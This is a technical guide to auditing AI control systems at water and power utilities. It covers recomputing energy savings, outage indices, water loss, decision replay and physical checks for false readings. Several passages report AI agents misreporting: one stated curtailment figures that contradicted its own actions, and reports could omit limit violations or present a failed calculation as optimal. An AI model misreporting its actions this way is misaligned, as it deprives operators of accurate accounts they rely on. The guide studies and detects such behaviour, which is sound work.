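| What the calculation covers | Fall in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Whole plant, if the AI system ran all the time | 5.4% |
| Whole plant, on days when the AI system ran at least part of the time | 3.5% |
| Whole plant, from installation onwards, whether or not the AI system was running | 3.0% |
| Whole plant, AI system always running, without weeks affected by deliberate shutdowns | 4.4% |
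| Aeration only, if the AI system ran all the time | about 11% |

All these figures can be correct. The 5.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 2.1 to 8.7 per cent, describes how the AI system performs when it is in control. A utility deciding whether to buy the system should probably look at the 3.0 per cent, because the system was off 42 per cent of the time after installation. In 46 per cent of those hours, the plant had withdrawn its permission for AI control. In another 24 per cent, Purecontrol's staff had taken over, and in the remaining 30 per cent, the connection had failed.

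Abitbol and colleagues expected the deliberate shutdowns to hide part of the saving. When they removed the affected weeks, 36 per cent of all weeks after installation, the estimate fell from 5.4 to 4.4 per cent instead of rising. The change is small compared with the statistical error, but it does not support the idea that the true saving is larger. All the estimates in the table cover only the first ten weeks after the AI system started, so an annual saving calculated from them is an extrapolation.

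Other published figures for the same system are higher. In May 2026, *AI and Climate Change*, by the same researchers (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues), reported a preliminary saving of nearly 10 per cent at about 15 plants, based on comparing days of full AI control with days of none. This comparison may overstate the saving, because the later study found that after installation, plants used 2.8 per cent more electricity than before when the AI system was off, mostly during deliberate shutdowns.

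Purecontrol's *Optimization of aeration for wastewater treatment* advertises an average saving of 15 per cent in energy costs. The study found 8.2 per cent for the whole plant. Aeration uses about half of a plant's electricity, so Purecontrol's figure could be right if it covers aeration alone. Its web page gives no boundary, period or baseline, so readers cannot check whether it does.

### Whether outsiders could recompute the French savings

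The economists recomputed the savings from detailed readings instead of accepting either company's figure, which is much better than most published evidence. But Purecontrol supplied the power readings and the record of when its own system was running. The study would probably get a 1 on the evidence scale from 0 to 3, because the companies could have altered these data. Comparing the power readings from a sample of plants with the electricity supplier's billing meters would be a cheap way to check them.

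The published averages are enough to check part of the arithmetic. The average plant used 66.9 kWh an hour, or about 11,240 kWh a week. A saving of 5.4 per cent would be 607 kWh a week, which agrees with the study's estimate. The average cost was €7.23 an hour, or about €1,215 a week. A saving of 8.2 per cent would be about €100 a week, but the study's estimate is €199, almost exactly double.

This may not be an error, because the researchers estimated the percentages and the euro amounts separately, and large plants count for more when the calculation is in euros. But the choice affects another headline figure, the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide. The study reports this as about −€6,300, meaning that the operator saves money while cutting emissions. With a weekly saving of €100, it would be about −€2,000. An auditor should ask for the calculation before repeating either number.

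The figure for the AI system's own electricity use also depends on what is counted. The study estimates 70 to 100 kWh per plant a year based on the power that Purecontrol's servers draw, which is less than 1 per cent of the saving. A broader internal assessment that includes data collection gives 400 to 500 kWh, which would be 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of the saving.

Claims about pumping usually provide less data for recomputing the reported figures. The Australian Water Association's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs* says Melbourne Water's project "is expected" to cut costs by 20 per cent, so there are no readings to check that figure against. The project in Fluid Handling's *Scottish Water cuts energy consumption by 60% with sustainable water technology* combined efficient new pumps with digital control, and the total saving does not show how much came from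 the control. Water Online's *Smarter Pumps, Lower Emissions* attributes a 30 per cent fall in San Jose Water's energy consumption to pumping at off-peak hours. Moving the same pumping to cheaper hours lowers the bill but does not by itself save electricity, so an auditor would need to know whether the 30 per cent refers to dollars or kilowatt-hours.

### Supply interruptions

Power companies often measure reliability with the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), the average number of minutes a customer spends without power in a year. If interruption *i* lasts *r*ᵢ minutes and affects *N*ᵢ customers, and the company has *N* customers in total, then

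SAIDI = Σ(*r*ᵢ*N*ᵢ) ÷ *N*.

A 90-minute interruption that affects 2,000 of a utility's 100,000 customers adds 1.8 minutes to its System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI). To recompute the index, the auditor needs the start, end, cause and number of affected customers for every interruption, including those the company left out.

Outage indices usually exclude short interruptions, but the cut-off varies. Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* gives it as 5 minutes in IEEE 1366, the engineering standard that most American utilities use, and 1 minute in Canada. If an AI system detects a fault and reroutes power in four minutes, when a crew would have taken an hour, the interruption is excluded under the American rule but still adds four minutes for each affected customer under the Canadian one.

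Companies may also report SAIDI without major events such as hurricanes. A Berkeley Lab presentation (2018) reports that SAIDI for 137 investor-owned American utilities in 2015 averaged 237 minutes with major events and 136 without, so excluding them lowered the average by 43 per cent.

IEEE 1366 defines a major event day as one whose SAIDI exceeds

*T* = exp(*α* + 2.5*β*),

where *α* is the mean and *β* the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of daily SAIDI, normally over the previous five years. If *α* is −2 and *β* is 1.5, the threshold is about 5.8 minutes.

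The AI system can change this threshold. *2.5 Beta Methodology* (Hann, Ji and Qureshi, 2013) points out that the calculation omits days without any interruption. Suppose an AI system prevents every interruption on what would have been the quietest tenth of days. Those days drop out of the calculation, so the remaining values are less spread out. After five years of this, the threshold falls to about 4.3 minutes, if the logarithms follow a normal distribution. A storm day with a SAIDI of 5 minutes then counts as a major event, and the index without major events falls by 5 minutes even though the storm did the same damage as before.

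Time stamp errors could also change which days exceed the threshold. USDA's *UEP Bulletin 1730A-119*, guidance for rural electricity suppliers, assigns an interruption that lasts several days entirely to the day it began. A ten-minute clock error around midnight could therefore assign an entire multi-day interruption to the wrong date.

Puerto Rico shows how much exclusions can affect a comparison between years. LUMA, which runs the island's distribution network, argued in its *Motion in Compliance* (2025) that the higher SAIDI in the 2024 financial year did not necessarily mean worse service, because the 2023 figure left out 37 major event days after Hurricane Fiona. The argument is reasonable, but LUMA has an interest in this conclusion and its own consultants reviewed the outage records. An auditor could test it by calculating SAIDI for both years with and without those days.

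Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2016) compared alternative exclusion methods in *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method* and found that each made the index steadier from year to year for some utilities and more erratic for others, so changing the method would not solve the problem. An auditor checking whether an AI system improved reliability should therefore publish the index with and without exclusions, and apply the same threshold before and after the system started.

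### Water quality and water loss

A water quality figure may be an average, a maximum or the share of samples within a limit. The auditor has to recompute the same statistic the utility reported, and check how the utility treated results too low for the laboratory to measure. Suppose six of ten ammonium samples average 0.30 milligrams per litre and the laboratory reports the other four as "below 0.10". Counting those four as 0.10 gives an average of 0.22, and counting them as zero gives 0.18. A utility that switched from the first rule to the second when its AI system started would report an 18 per cent fall in average ammonium even if the water had not changed.

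A reported percentage can also describe a change in odds rather than in the pass rate. Abitbol and colleagues found that AI control raised the odds of meeting ammonium limits by 79 per cent. Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. If a plant passed 95 per cent of its tests before AI control, its odds were 19 to 1. Raising them by 79 per cent gives 34 to 1, or a pass rate of about 97 per cent.

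For water loss, a simple formula is

loss = water supplied − authorised use,

where authorised use includes estimates for unmetered uses such as firefighting. The result includes theft and customers' faulty meters as well as leaks, so a utility that claims less leakage has to estimate those and subtract them.

A small difference between two large numbers is very sensitive to error. Suppose a district receives 1,000,000 cubic metres a year and its customers use 850,000, which leaves a loss of 150,000. With standard errors of 1 per cent for the supply and 2 per cent for the use, the loss has a standard error of

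√(10,000² + 17,000²) ≈ 19,700 cubic metres,

or 13 per cent. If the errors in two years are independent, the change in loss between them has a standard error of about 27,900 cubic metres. A 15 per cent reduction in loss would be only 22,500, so the auditor could not distinguish it from no change. As with energy savings, a constant meter error mostly cancels out.

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) lists a 15 per cent leakage reduction from AI leak detection in Thames Water's pilot zones, citing only trade reporting. To assess the figure, an auditor would need the supply and use in each zone, the meter errors, and how Thames Water chose the zones. If it chose those with the worst leaks in one year, some would probably have improved the next year anyway.

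### Investigating a mismatch

When the auditor's figure differs from the reported one, it saves time to check the possible causes in this order:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The two figures differ by a constant factor, such as 3.6 or 1,000 | Work out one day's total by hand |
| Clock | Annual totals match, but daily or peak-hour totals don't | Shift one series by an hour, or by the known clock error |
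| Missing data | The difference comes from a few days | Use only the hours that both datasets contain |
| Exclusions | The figures match once the auditor drops certain hours | Restore those hours and ask why the operator left them out |
| Baseline | Metered totals match, but savings don't | Use the operator's baseline with the auditor's meter data |
| Code error | The same data and rules give different results | Run both programs on ten rows with a known answer |
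| Altered readings | Stored values differ from an older copy or another meter | Compare backups, signed readings and billing data |

The early checks take minutes, and they find mistakes that can look like more serious problems. For example, the French plants' 10-minute readings are in kilowatts, so a program that adds up the six readings for an hour without dividing by six reports six times the true electricity use. An auditor who hadn't checked the units might suspect that someone had tampered with the meter.

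Missing data need particular care when the operator's figure comes from the historian and the auditor's from the controller, because the historian's compression can shift an average slightly without leaving an obvious gap.

Independent code does not protect against a mistake in a shared reference. ASHRAE (2019) corrected the formula for the correlation *ρ* in the 2014 edition of Guideline 14, which had been printed with a fraction inverted. An operator and an auditor who both followed the printed formula would have calculated the same wrong uncertainty. Testing their code on a small dataset with an answer worked out from first principles would have exposed the error.

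After finding one cause, the auditor should continue down the list until the remaining difference is no larger than rounding. If restoring the skipped hours had lowered the small utility's figure only from 12 to 10 per cent, the last percentage point would have to have another cause.

The auditor should consider altered readings last, because an honest correction or a faulty sensor can leave the same traces. The auditor should still secure the backups and edit logs at the start, before asking the operator about a mismatch, because they may be the only evidence left if the other explanations fail. Comparing the readings with those from another party's meter can then show whose figures are wrong. According to Water Online, San Jose Water used its own data this way to find that its electricity supplier had overcharged it by 5 per cent, and it recovered the money.

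## Recomputing the AI system's decisions

At 14:00, the AI system at a hypothetical water utility schedules two pumps that fill a storage tank. The tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres, currently contains 600, and must keep at least 200 in reserve. The forecast demand is 300 cubic metres an hour for three hours, after which electricity gets cheaper. Each pump adds 250 cubic metres an hour. The AI system orders four pump-hours, with both pumps running in the first hour and one in each of the next two.

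An auditor can test this decision in three ways:

| Test | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Did this version of the AI system, on these inputs, produce this output? | The exact version, the inputs as the system received them, and its random settings |
| Re-performance | Does an independent physical model find the action safe and within the rules? | A model of the tank or network, its condition at 14:00, and the limits then in force |
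| Comparison with alternatives | Was a better action available at the time? | The other options, their costs, and the information available at 14:00 |

An exact replay may reproduce a dangerous order, and a safe order may still waste money, so the auditor should report separately whether the replay matched the original order, whether the order was safe, and whether it wasted money.

### Replaying a decision

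To replay the pump schedule, the auditor needs a copy of the AI system as it was at 14:00. The copy has to include everything that can affect the output, such as the fitted coefficients, the settings, any memory of earlier readings, and later steps like rounding to whole pump-hours. If the system keeps learning, the utility has to save a copy after every update.

Electricity pricing offers a good precedent, although it doesn't involve AI. New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, has its own replica of the software that sets wholesale prices and schedules power stations. *Final pricing error identified by vSPD* describes how the regulator collects the previous day's inputs each morning, recalculates every price, and compares the results with the published ones. On 11 December 2012, this check showed that prices at one location had been $0.62 and $0.68 per megawatt-hour too low for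 two half-hour periods. The grid operator had entered a demand of 9.0 megawatts by hand to manage the network, and nobody had replaced it with the metered values of 10.1 and 9.8 megawatts before the final calculation. The error amounted to only about $6.46, so the regulator didn't change the prices.

The two programs use identical formulas, and the regulator says that price differences between them "invariably" come from how the inputs were prepared. The replica exposed the mistake only because it did not use the manual value. An exact replay would have reproduced the wrong prices. An auditor of an AI system should therefore run the model twice, first on the inputs it received, to test the model, and then on inputs rebuilt from the raw readings, to test how the data was prepared.

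A replica must be updated when the original software changes. The Electricity Authority's *Updates to the vectorised scheduling, pricing and dispatch model* describes changes to the replica to match a new version of the pricing software, due on 23 June 2026, that includes a temporary fix for physically impossible battery schedules. Independent auditors also check the replica, but the Authority acknowledges that the replica is likely to change again soon after each audit.

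Unlogged operator overrides make mismatches harder to explain. Suppose the AI system ordered two pump-hours and an operator raised the order to four without logging the change. The replay gives two and the control system's record shows four, so the auditor can't tell whether an operator intervened, the log is false or the model version is wrong. The surrounding decisions may help, since a single mismatch among many matches suggests an override, while a run of mismatches from a particular moment suggests a change of version. The auditor should replay each decision from its own logged inputs, because if each replayed result fed into the next, a single override would make all the later replays wrong.

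### Numerical differences

Even with the right version and inputs, recomputing a decision may not give exactly the same output, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the result is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again.

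For a model that calculates a chemical dose, such differences usually change only a distant decimal place, and the auditor can allow for them with a small tolerance. They matter more near a threshold. In K-water's coagulant software, for example, a tiny difference at the boundary between two of its ten water classes might change the dose noticeably. When a replay fails, the auditor should check whether the inputs were close to such a boundary.

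Language models are much more sensitive because they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. Yuan and colleagues made their models always pick the most probable token, which should have removed all randomness. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the two answers differed from that word on.

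One study tested four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the 16-bit format BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero, and the differences on other tasks nearly disappeared.

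A utility that uses a model hosted by an outside provider can't control these conditions. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The model's answer to an operator could therefore depend on how busy the provider was, and an auditor can't recreate that load. The paper also describes software that gives identical results however requests are grouped, which a utility could require in its contract.

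### Replaying language-model agents

Most language models also choose tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable ones. A single replay that gives a different answer is therefore no evidence that the log is false, so the auditor has to repeat the run many times. If none of 20 independent replays under the original conditions gives the logged answer, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model would produce it less than about 14 per cent of the time. This makes the log suspicious but doesn't prove that someone changed it.

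When an agent calls other programs, known as tools, the auditor has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks. One agent handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84 per cent of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first also called the tool for alerting a person. Similarly, a pump-scheduling agent could order four pump-hours in each of two runs but warn the operator in only one.

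The number of runs affects such percentages. As Khatchadourian points out, if an agent gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the probability that all runs agree is 73 per cent for three runs but only 43 per cent for eight. The tests used synthetic tasks and models from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how newer agents would behave in a control room.

Faults in this study's logs could easily mislead an auditor. Some logs recorded a sampling temperature of zero when the request had omitted the setting and the provider's default had applied. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on its list without marking these cases in the log. An auditor should ask for the request exactly as the provider received it, and for the model's full answer as well as the decision extracted from it.

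The auditor also has to control what the tools return. If the agent looks up the tank level during a replay, it has to get the level at 14:00, not the current one. Stored responses aren't always enough, because the agent may make a query it didn't make the first time. The auditor needs a rule for new queries, such as answering them from the historian or stopping the run.

Another method avoids the randomness by not calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the software logs every model response and reads it back during a replay. The replay can show how the order for four pump-hours followed from the logged responses, but not that the model gave those responses. If somebody had changed a logged response from two pump-hours to four, the replay would reproduce the altered version.

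*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result doesn't require identical model output, and calls for a record that links the input, the check on the proposed result, and the state the process then accepted. This approach seems practical for a utility. If ordinary code checks every pump order against fixed limits before the control system accepts it, the auditor can rerun that check exactly, even when the agent's text can't be reproduced.

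### Checking the action with a physical model

Re-performance doesn't require access to the AI model, which makes it useful when a vendor refuses to provide a copy. The auditor puts the logged action into a separate physical model and checks whether the result stays within the limits. For the tank, the model is one line:

new level = old level + 250 × pumps running − demand.

If demand matches the forecast, the four pump-hours take the tank from 600 cubic metres to 800, then 750, then 700. It never overflows or falls below 200, so the order passes.

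A whole water network needs a hydraulic model, such as the free program EPANET, which calculates flows and pressures in every pipe. For a power network, the auditor uses a power-flow model. At each connection point *i*, the power fed in must equal the power that flows out along the lines:

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ(*G*ᵢⱼ cos *θ*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ sin *θ*ᵢⱼ),

where *V* is voltage, *θ*ᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between points *i* and *j*, and *G* and *B* describe the electrical properties of the lines. A second equation of the same kind covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. The solver adjusts the voltages and angles until all the equations hold.

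For small changes, a linear approximation is often enough. Suppose the voltage at a solar farm is 1.030 times its nominal value, and each extra megawatt raises it by 0.012. If an AI system let the farm produce 2 more megawatts, the voltage would rise to 1.054, above a limit of 1.05. The auditor would reject this action regardless of the system's reasons.

The result depends on the physical model being right. If the network plan shows a valve as open when a crew had closed it, the model may show an action as safe when it cut off water to a street. The auditor should first check that the model reproduces measured pressures or voltages on ordinary days. If the solver doesn't find a solution, the test has no result, and the auditor shouldn't count the action as safe. False readings that reach both the AI system and the auditor's model will cause errors in both.

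### GridAnchor

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) automates this test for a simulated rural power network run by three AI agents. The first agent forecasts electricity demand and available renewable power, and the second estimates voltages. The third, a very small language model, decides every 15 minutes how much to charge or discharge the batteries and how much renewable output to hold back. Each agent passes on its figures without an uncertainty estimate. Bahi and Masrur count a figure as a hallucination if its error exceeds a set tolerance, which for voltage is 1% of the nominal value.

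GridAnchor stands between the agents and the equipment and works in four steps:

1. It calculates residuals, the differences between the agents' figures, the measurements and a linear model of the grid. If the estimated voltage is 1.040 where a meter reads 1.020, that residual is 0.020.
2. A neural network uses these residuals to give each figure a suspicion score.
3. The software compares the score with those of *n* figures known to be correct. If *k* of them scored at least as high, it calculates *p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*n* + 1). With 999 correct figures and a *k* of 4, *p* is 0.005. It flags the figures with the lowest values of *p*.
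4. It replaces flagged forecasts and voltages with more plausible values and runs the later agents again. If the new action also looks wrong, it makes the smallest change that should keep the voltages within their limits.

Bahi and Masrur measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises towards a maximum of 1 as a detector finds more of the bad messages with fewer false alarms. GridAnchor scored 0.846, and the best of six baseline detectors scored 0.837. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.014 to 0.032, includes zero, so the test doesn't show that GridAnchor is better. A self-consistency check, which compares each figure with repeated calculations by similar models, scored 0.874 when the researchers gave it the same error tolerances that GridAnchor had learned from. The difference between this score and GridAnchor's is not statistically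 significant either.

When set to flag 1 per cent of good messages, GridAnchor caught 81.4 per cent of bad ones. Because only 3.7 per cent of messages were bad, about a quarter of its alarms would be false. It did best on voltages and actions, which the physics of the grid constrains tightly. Repeated calculation worked better for forecasts, because one customer's demand hardly affects the other measurements.

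Bahi and Masrur then let the agents control the simulated grid for 16 test days with deliberate errors added. Without protection, 0.07 per cent of the voltage values (roughly 100 out of 150,000) were outside the limits. In the worst case, a unit or scale error by the third agent pushed the voltage to 1.067 at seven points. With GridAnchor, all voltages stayed within the limits, and the agents curtailed 8.9 per cent more renewable energy than a controller that knew the true state of the grid. Two simpler detectors with the same repair steps left only 0.0002 per cent of values outside the limits, so most of the benefit may come from the repairs. The study used no field data, and an agent based on a large commercial language model might make different mistakes.

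GridAnchor mostly misses old messages that are internally consistent, scoring only 0.224 on them. If the first agent resends its 13:00 forecast at 14:00, the figures still fit together and are close to the current measurements. The self-consistency check scored above 0.93 on these messages because it recalculated the forecast. An auditor with the logged inputs can do the same by replaying the 14:00 forecast and comparing it with the message. This is a good reason to combine replay with physical checks.

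### A stated reason that contradicts the action

An agent may describe its action wrongly even when the action is safe. In GridAnchor's simulations, the third agent states two figures along with each action: the highest voltage it expects afterwards, *X*, and the total renewable power it is curtailing, *C*. The software calculates both from the action itself and takes the differences:

*r*X = *X* − highest predicted voltage

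*r*C = *C* − Σ(share curtailed × renewable power available),

where the sum covers all zones of the network. Suppose the agent curtails 20 per cent of 10 megawatts in one zone and 10 per cent of 5 megawatts in another. The total is 2.5 megawatts. If the agent states 1.0, *r*C is −1.5 megawatts. The tolerance in the simulated network works out at about 0.76 megawatts, so the statement contradicts the action.

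During the tests, the agent made 18 such false statements about curtailment unprompted, and GridAnchor flagged them all. With so few natural cases, this perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. GridAnchor did much worse when the researchers inserted contradictions of different sizes, scoring 0.577.

The test covers the stated consequences of an action, not the real cause of the decision. If an agent writes that it curtailed a wind farm to protect a transformer, an auditor can check whether the transformer was near its limit. That would show whether the reason was plausible, but not whether it influenced the agent's output. The voltage test also starts from the second agent's estimates, so an error in them could make an accurate statement look false.

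### Rerunning the solver behind an agent's report

Rojas and colleagues apply a similar rule to written reports. The language model may choose a calculation and explain it, but every number must come from a trusted solver and pass a check. They tested agents on three tasks that have such a solver and recomputed every performance figure by rerunning the solver on the agent's output. They accepted an agent's claim to have repaired a network only if this rerun found no remaining violations.

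Their work on electric-car charging shows why this is necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without a solver, produced charging schedules that cost an average of $62.84, compared with $100.83 for the best possible schedule. The apparent saving of 38 per cent is misleading because the cheaper schedules left 265 kWh of requested charging undelivered, compared with 28 kWh for the best one.

To check the report itself, Rojas and colleagues calculate

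faithfulness = reported numbers that match the solver ÷ all reported numbers,

with a tolerance for each quantity, such as 0.001 of nominal voltage, 1 per cent of a line's flow or one cent of cost. If nine of ten numbers match, the score is 0.9. Sometimes a report's own figures are enough to reveal a mistake. One model correctly gave a total of 900 watts of active power and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, but put the reactive power at 100. The first two figures imply √(913.2² − 900²), or about 155.

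This score covers only the numbers that appear in the report, so an agent that correctly reports nine safe voltages but omits a tenth that broke the limit would score 1. The auditor should therefore also list every violation the solver finds and look for each one in the report. The auditor should also check whether the solver reached a solution. Rojas and colleagues consider reporting a failed calculation as an optimal result to be the most damaging error of this kind.

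No solver can give the right forecast in advance, but the auditor can check that a demand forecast is within a possible range when the agent makes it and measure its error afterwards. When a solver can recompute a decision, using a different solver with the auditor's own network model is a stronger check than rerunning the utility's copy, which would repeat any mistake in the utility's network file.

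### Comparing the decision with alternatives

The four pump-hours scheduled for the tank were safe, but the auditor also has to check whether a cheaper schedule would have been enough. The utility was forecast to need 900 cubic metres over three hours and could take 400 from the tank without touching the reserve. The pumps had to supply the other 500, which takes two pump-hours. Running one pump for the first two hours would have left the tank at exactly its reserve of 200 cubic metres at 17:00.

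The timing of the pumping matters as well as the total. If the utility had left both pump-hours until the last hour, the tank would have been empty by 16:00. An alternative therefore has to pass the same physical test as the original decision before the auditor can call it better.

The British grid operator NESO publishes a comparison of this kind for its control room, where engineers pay power stations and batteries to change their output. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) describes how NESO compares the accepted offers with the cheapest available combination every five minutes. Suppose the engineers buy 10 megawatt-hours from a gas plant at £120 each while a battery offers 4 at £90 each. The cheapest combination would be 4 from the battery and 6 from the gas plant. The engineers skipped the battery's 4 megawatt-hours out of the 10 they needed, so the skip rate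 is 40 per cent.

NESO removes, in five stages, options that the engineers couldn't have used, such as idle plants that need more than half an hour's notice and units whose extra output would overload a line. Without these exclusions, the method would count rejections of impossible options as engineers' errors. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the average skip rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, and notes that some skips are unavoidable.

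Choosing the exclusions is difficult. A later NESO review found that units already helping to steady the grid's frequency could wrongly appear as skipped. The effect was strong enough that NESO changed the method. The method also ignores how fast each unit can change its output, but the review found that this had only a weak effect.

Outsiders can repeat much of the calculation from public market data, and NESO has released a dataset for replicating its analysis of the costs. But NESO doesn't publish the flows and limits for congested lines, so outsiders can't fully check the exclusions that depend on them. An auditor of an AI system should ask for this kind of data under a confidentiality agreement.

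A skip rate also takes the amount of energy the engineers bought as given. The same method applied to the tank would identify the pumps that could supply four pump-hours most cheaply, but would not show that the forecast required only two.

### Judging by information or by outcome

Actual demand turned out to be 450 cubic metres an hour, or 1,350 over the three hours. After using 400 from the tank, the pumps had to supply 950, which takes 3.8 pump-hours. The table gives the tank's contents in cubic metres under each schedule:

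| Time | Four pump-hours, forecast demand | Two pump-hours, forecast demand | Four pump-hours, actual demand | Two pump-hours, actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 15:00 | 800 | 550 | 650 | 400 |
| 16:00 | 750 | 500 | 450 | 200 |
| 17:00 | 700 | 200 | 250 | Empty from about 16:27 |

Based on the logged forecast, the AI system's decision was wasteful. If each pump uses 75 kWh an hour and electricity costs €0.30 per kWh before 17:00 and €0.10 afterwards, pumping the extra 500 cubic metres early cost €30 more than waiting. In hindsight the decision was right, because two pump-hours would have emptied the tank.

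Before seeing the results, the auditor has to choose whether to judge decisions by their outcomes or by the information available at the time. Otherwise the utility could use whichever standard excused each decision, defending a wasteful order by its lucky outcome and a failed one by the forecast. For a single decision, the information available at 14:00 is usually the fairer standard, because judging by the outcome would reward an AI system that ignored a good forecast and happened to be right.

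That information includes the forecast's uncertainty. If the logged forecast had a likely range of 250 to 450 cubic metres an hour, four pump-hours would have been a reasonable precaution. The auditor should also check that the log is complete, because a sensible order could look wasteful if the AI system received a heat warning that is missing from the log.

Another alternative was to wait. With one pump running, the tank would have held 400 cubic metres at 15:00 instead of the expected 550. If the AI system could revise its plan every hour, it could then have ordered another 2.8 pump-hours and kept the reserve intact. Ordering all four at the start was necessary only if nobody could change the schedule before 17:00.

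Outcomes become more useful over many decisions. Suppose the schedule really was fixed, the AI system ordered two extra pump-hours every day, and demand reached 450 on one day in a hundred. The precaution would cost €10,950 a year and prevent between three and four emergencies, at about €3,000 each. Whether that is worth paying is for the utility to decide, but the auditor can calculate the price. For the single decision at 14:00, the finding might read:

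Replaying the logged inputs reproduces the AI system's recorded order of four pump-hours, which was safe and within the rules. Two pump-hours would have been enough on the forecast available at 14:00, and the other two added about €30 to the cost. Actual demand later required 3.8 pump-hours, but we judged the order wasteful because we assessed it on the information available when the system placed it.

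## Testing unauthenticated readings against physical laws

An auditor who checks a decision with a physical model depends on its input readings, and most plants can't prove that their readings are authentic. The auditor can still test whether the readings are physically consistent with each other. For example, a change in the amount of water in a tank must match the flow in and out, so a false reading from one sensor often conflicts with the readings from others nearby.

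### A reservoir that doesn't add up

A hypothetical reservoir has vertical walls and a surface area of 400 square metres. For one hour, its meters show 500 cubic metres flowing in and 420 flowing out. The reservoir should gain 80 cubic metres, so its level should rise by 80 ÷ 400 = 0.20 metres. The level sensor shows a rise of only 0.05 metres, which corresponds to a gain of 20 cubic metres and leaves a residual of 60 cubic metres.

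Ordinary meter errors could explain some of this. Suppose each flow meter has a standard error of 2 per cent and each level reading has one of 0.01 metres. In cubic metres, that makes 10 for the inflow, 8.4 for the outflow, and 4 for each of the two level readings needed to calculate the rise. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the residual is

√(10² + 8.4² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 14.2 cubic metres.

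The missing 60 cubic metres are 4.2 times this. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 40,000 hours. The auditor can conclude that something is wrong, but not that the level sensor is at fault. The true inflow may have been 440, the true outflow may have been 480, or the reservoir may have lost water through a crack or an unmetered overflow pipe.

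Suppose the level sensor was wrong and the water really rose by 0.20 metres. If the outflow reading is also false, at 480 instead of 420, the predicted rise becomes (500 − 480) ÷ 400 = 0.05 metres, which matches the level sensor. The residual is zero, so the test passes even though two of the three readings are false. If the utility reports its electricity use per cubic metre delivered, the false outflow alone makes that figure 12.5 per cent too low.

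A plant without flow meters can use a rougher version of the test. Ahmed and Zhou apply the same equation to the first tank of a water treatment testbed in Singapore, but predict the level from whether the inlet valve is open and whether the outlet pump is running. The auditor then depends on the record of valve and pump commands, which somebody could also have falsified.

### Errors that are too small or too similar

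If the auditor investigates only residuals above three standard errors, an hourly discrepancy of up to about 43 cubic metres goes uninvestigated. An outflow reading 20 cubic metres too high would therefore go unnoticed in any single hour.

Adding up a whole day may expose it, because the discrepancy grows to 480 cubic metres. If the flow meters' errors vary randomly from hour to hour, they partly cancel, and the standard error for the day is only about 64 cubic metres, so the discrepancy is obvious. If the meters are always wrong by the same amount because of poor calibration, the errors add up too, and the standard error is about 313 cubic metres, so the discrepancy could plausibly be meter error.

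The auditor can account for a constant calibration error by comparing periods. If the residual averaged 5 cubic metres an hour before the AI system started and 25 afterwards, that error can't explain the increase. A new leak could explain it, so the auditor still has to look for one.

Some errors never show up in a mass balance. A level sensor that always reads half a metre too high gives the correct rise, because the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one reading from the other. An error that affects both flow meters by the same percentage also mostly cancels. If both read 10 per cent high, they show 550 and 462 cubic metres, and the residual is only 8. Such an error is even harder to detect over a longer period. When the reservoir returns to its starting level after a day, the true inflow and outflow are equal, and raising both by 10 per cent leaves no residual.

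Overstated flow can inflate claimed savings because it makes electricity use per cubic metre look too low. A balance between two flow meters won't reveal the error if one technician calibrated both against the same faulty standard.

### Fitting many readings at once

A power network can have more than a thousand meters, so engineers test them together. They write the measurements as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

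where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state of the network, such as its voltages, and *e* the measurement errors. The matrix *H* states what each meter would read for a given state if it had no error. In the reservoir, the unknowns are the true inflow and outflow, and there are three readings:

*z*₁ = inflow + *e*₁

*z*₂ = outflow + *e*₂

*z*₃ = inflow − outflow + *e*₃,

where *z*₃ is the water gained according to the level sensor. Software then finds the state that fits all the readings best, giving more weight to accurate meters:

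*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*.

*W* contains one divided by the square of each meter's standard error. The result, *x̂*, is called a state estimate. For the readings of 500, 420 and 20, it puts the inflow at 470.4 and the outflow at 440.9, which implies a gain of 29.5. The method adjusts every reading a little so that inflow minus outflow equals the gain.

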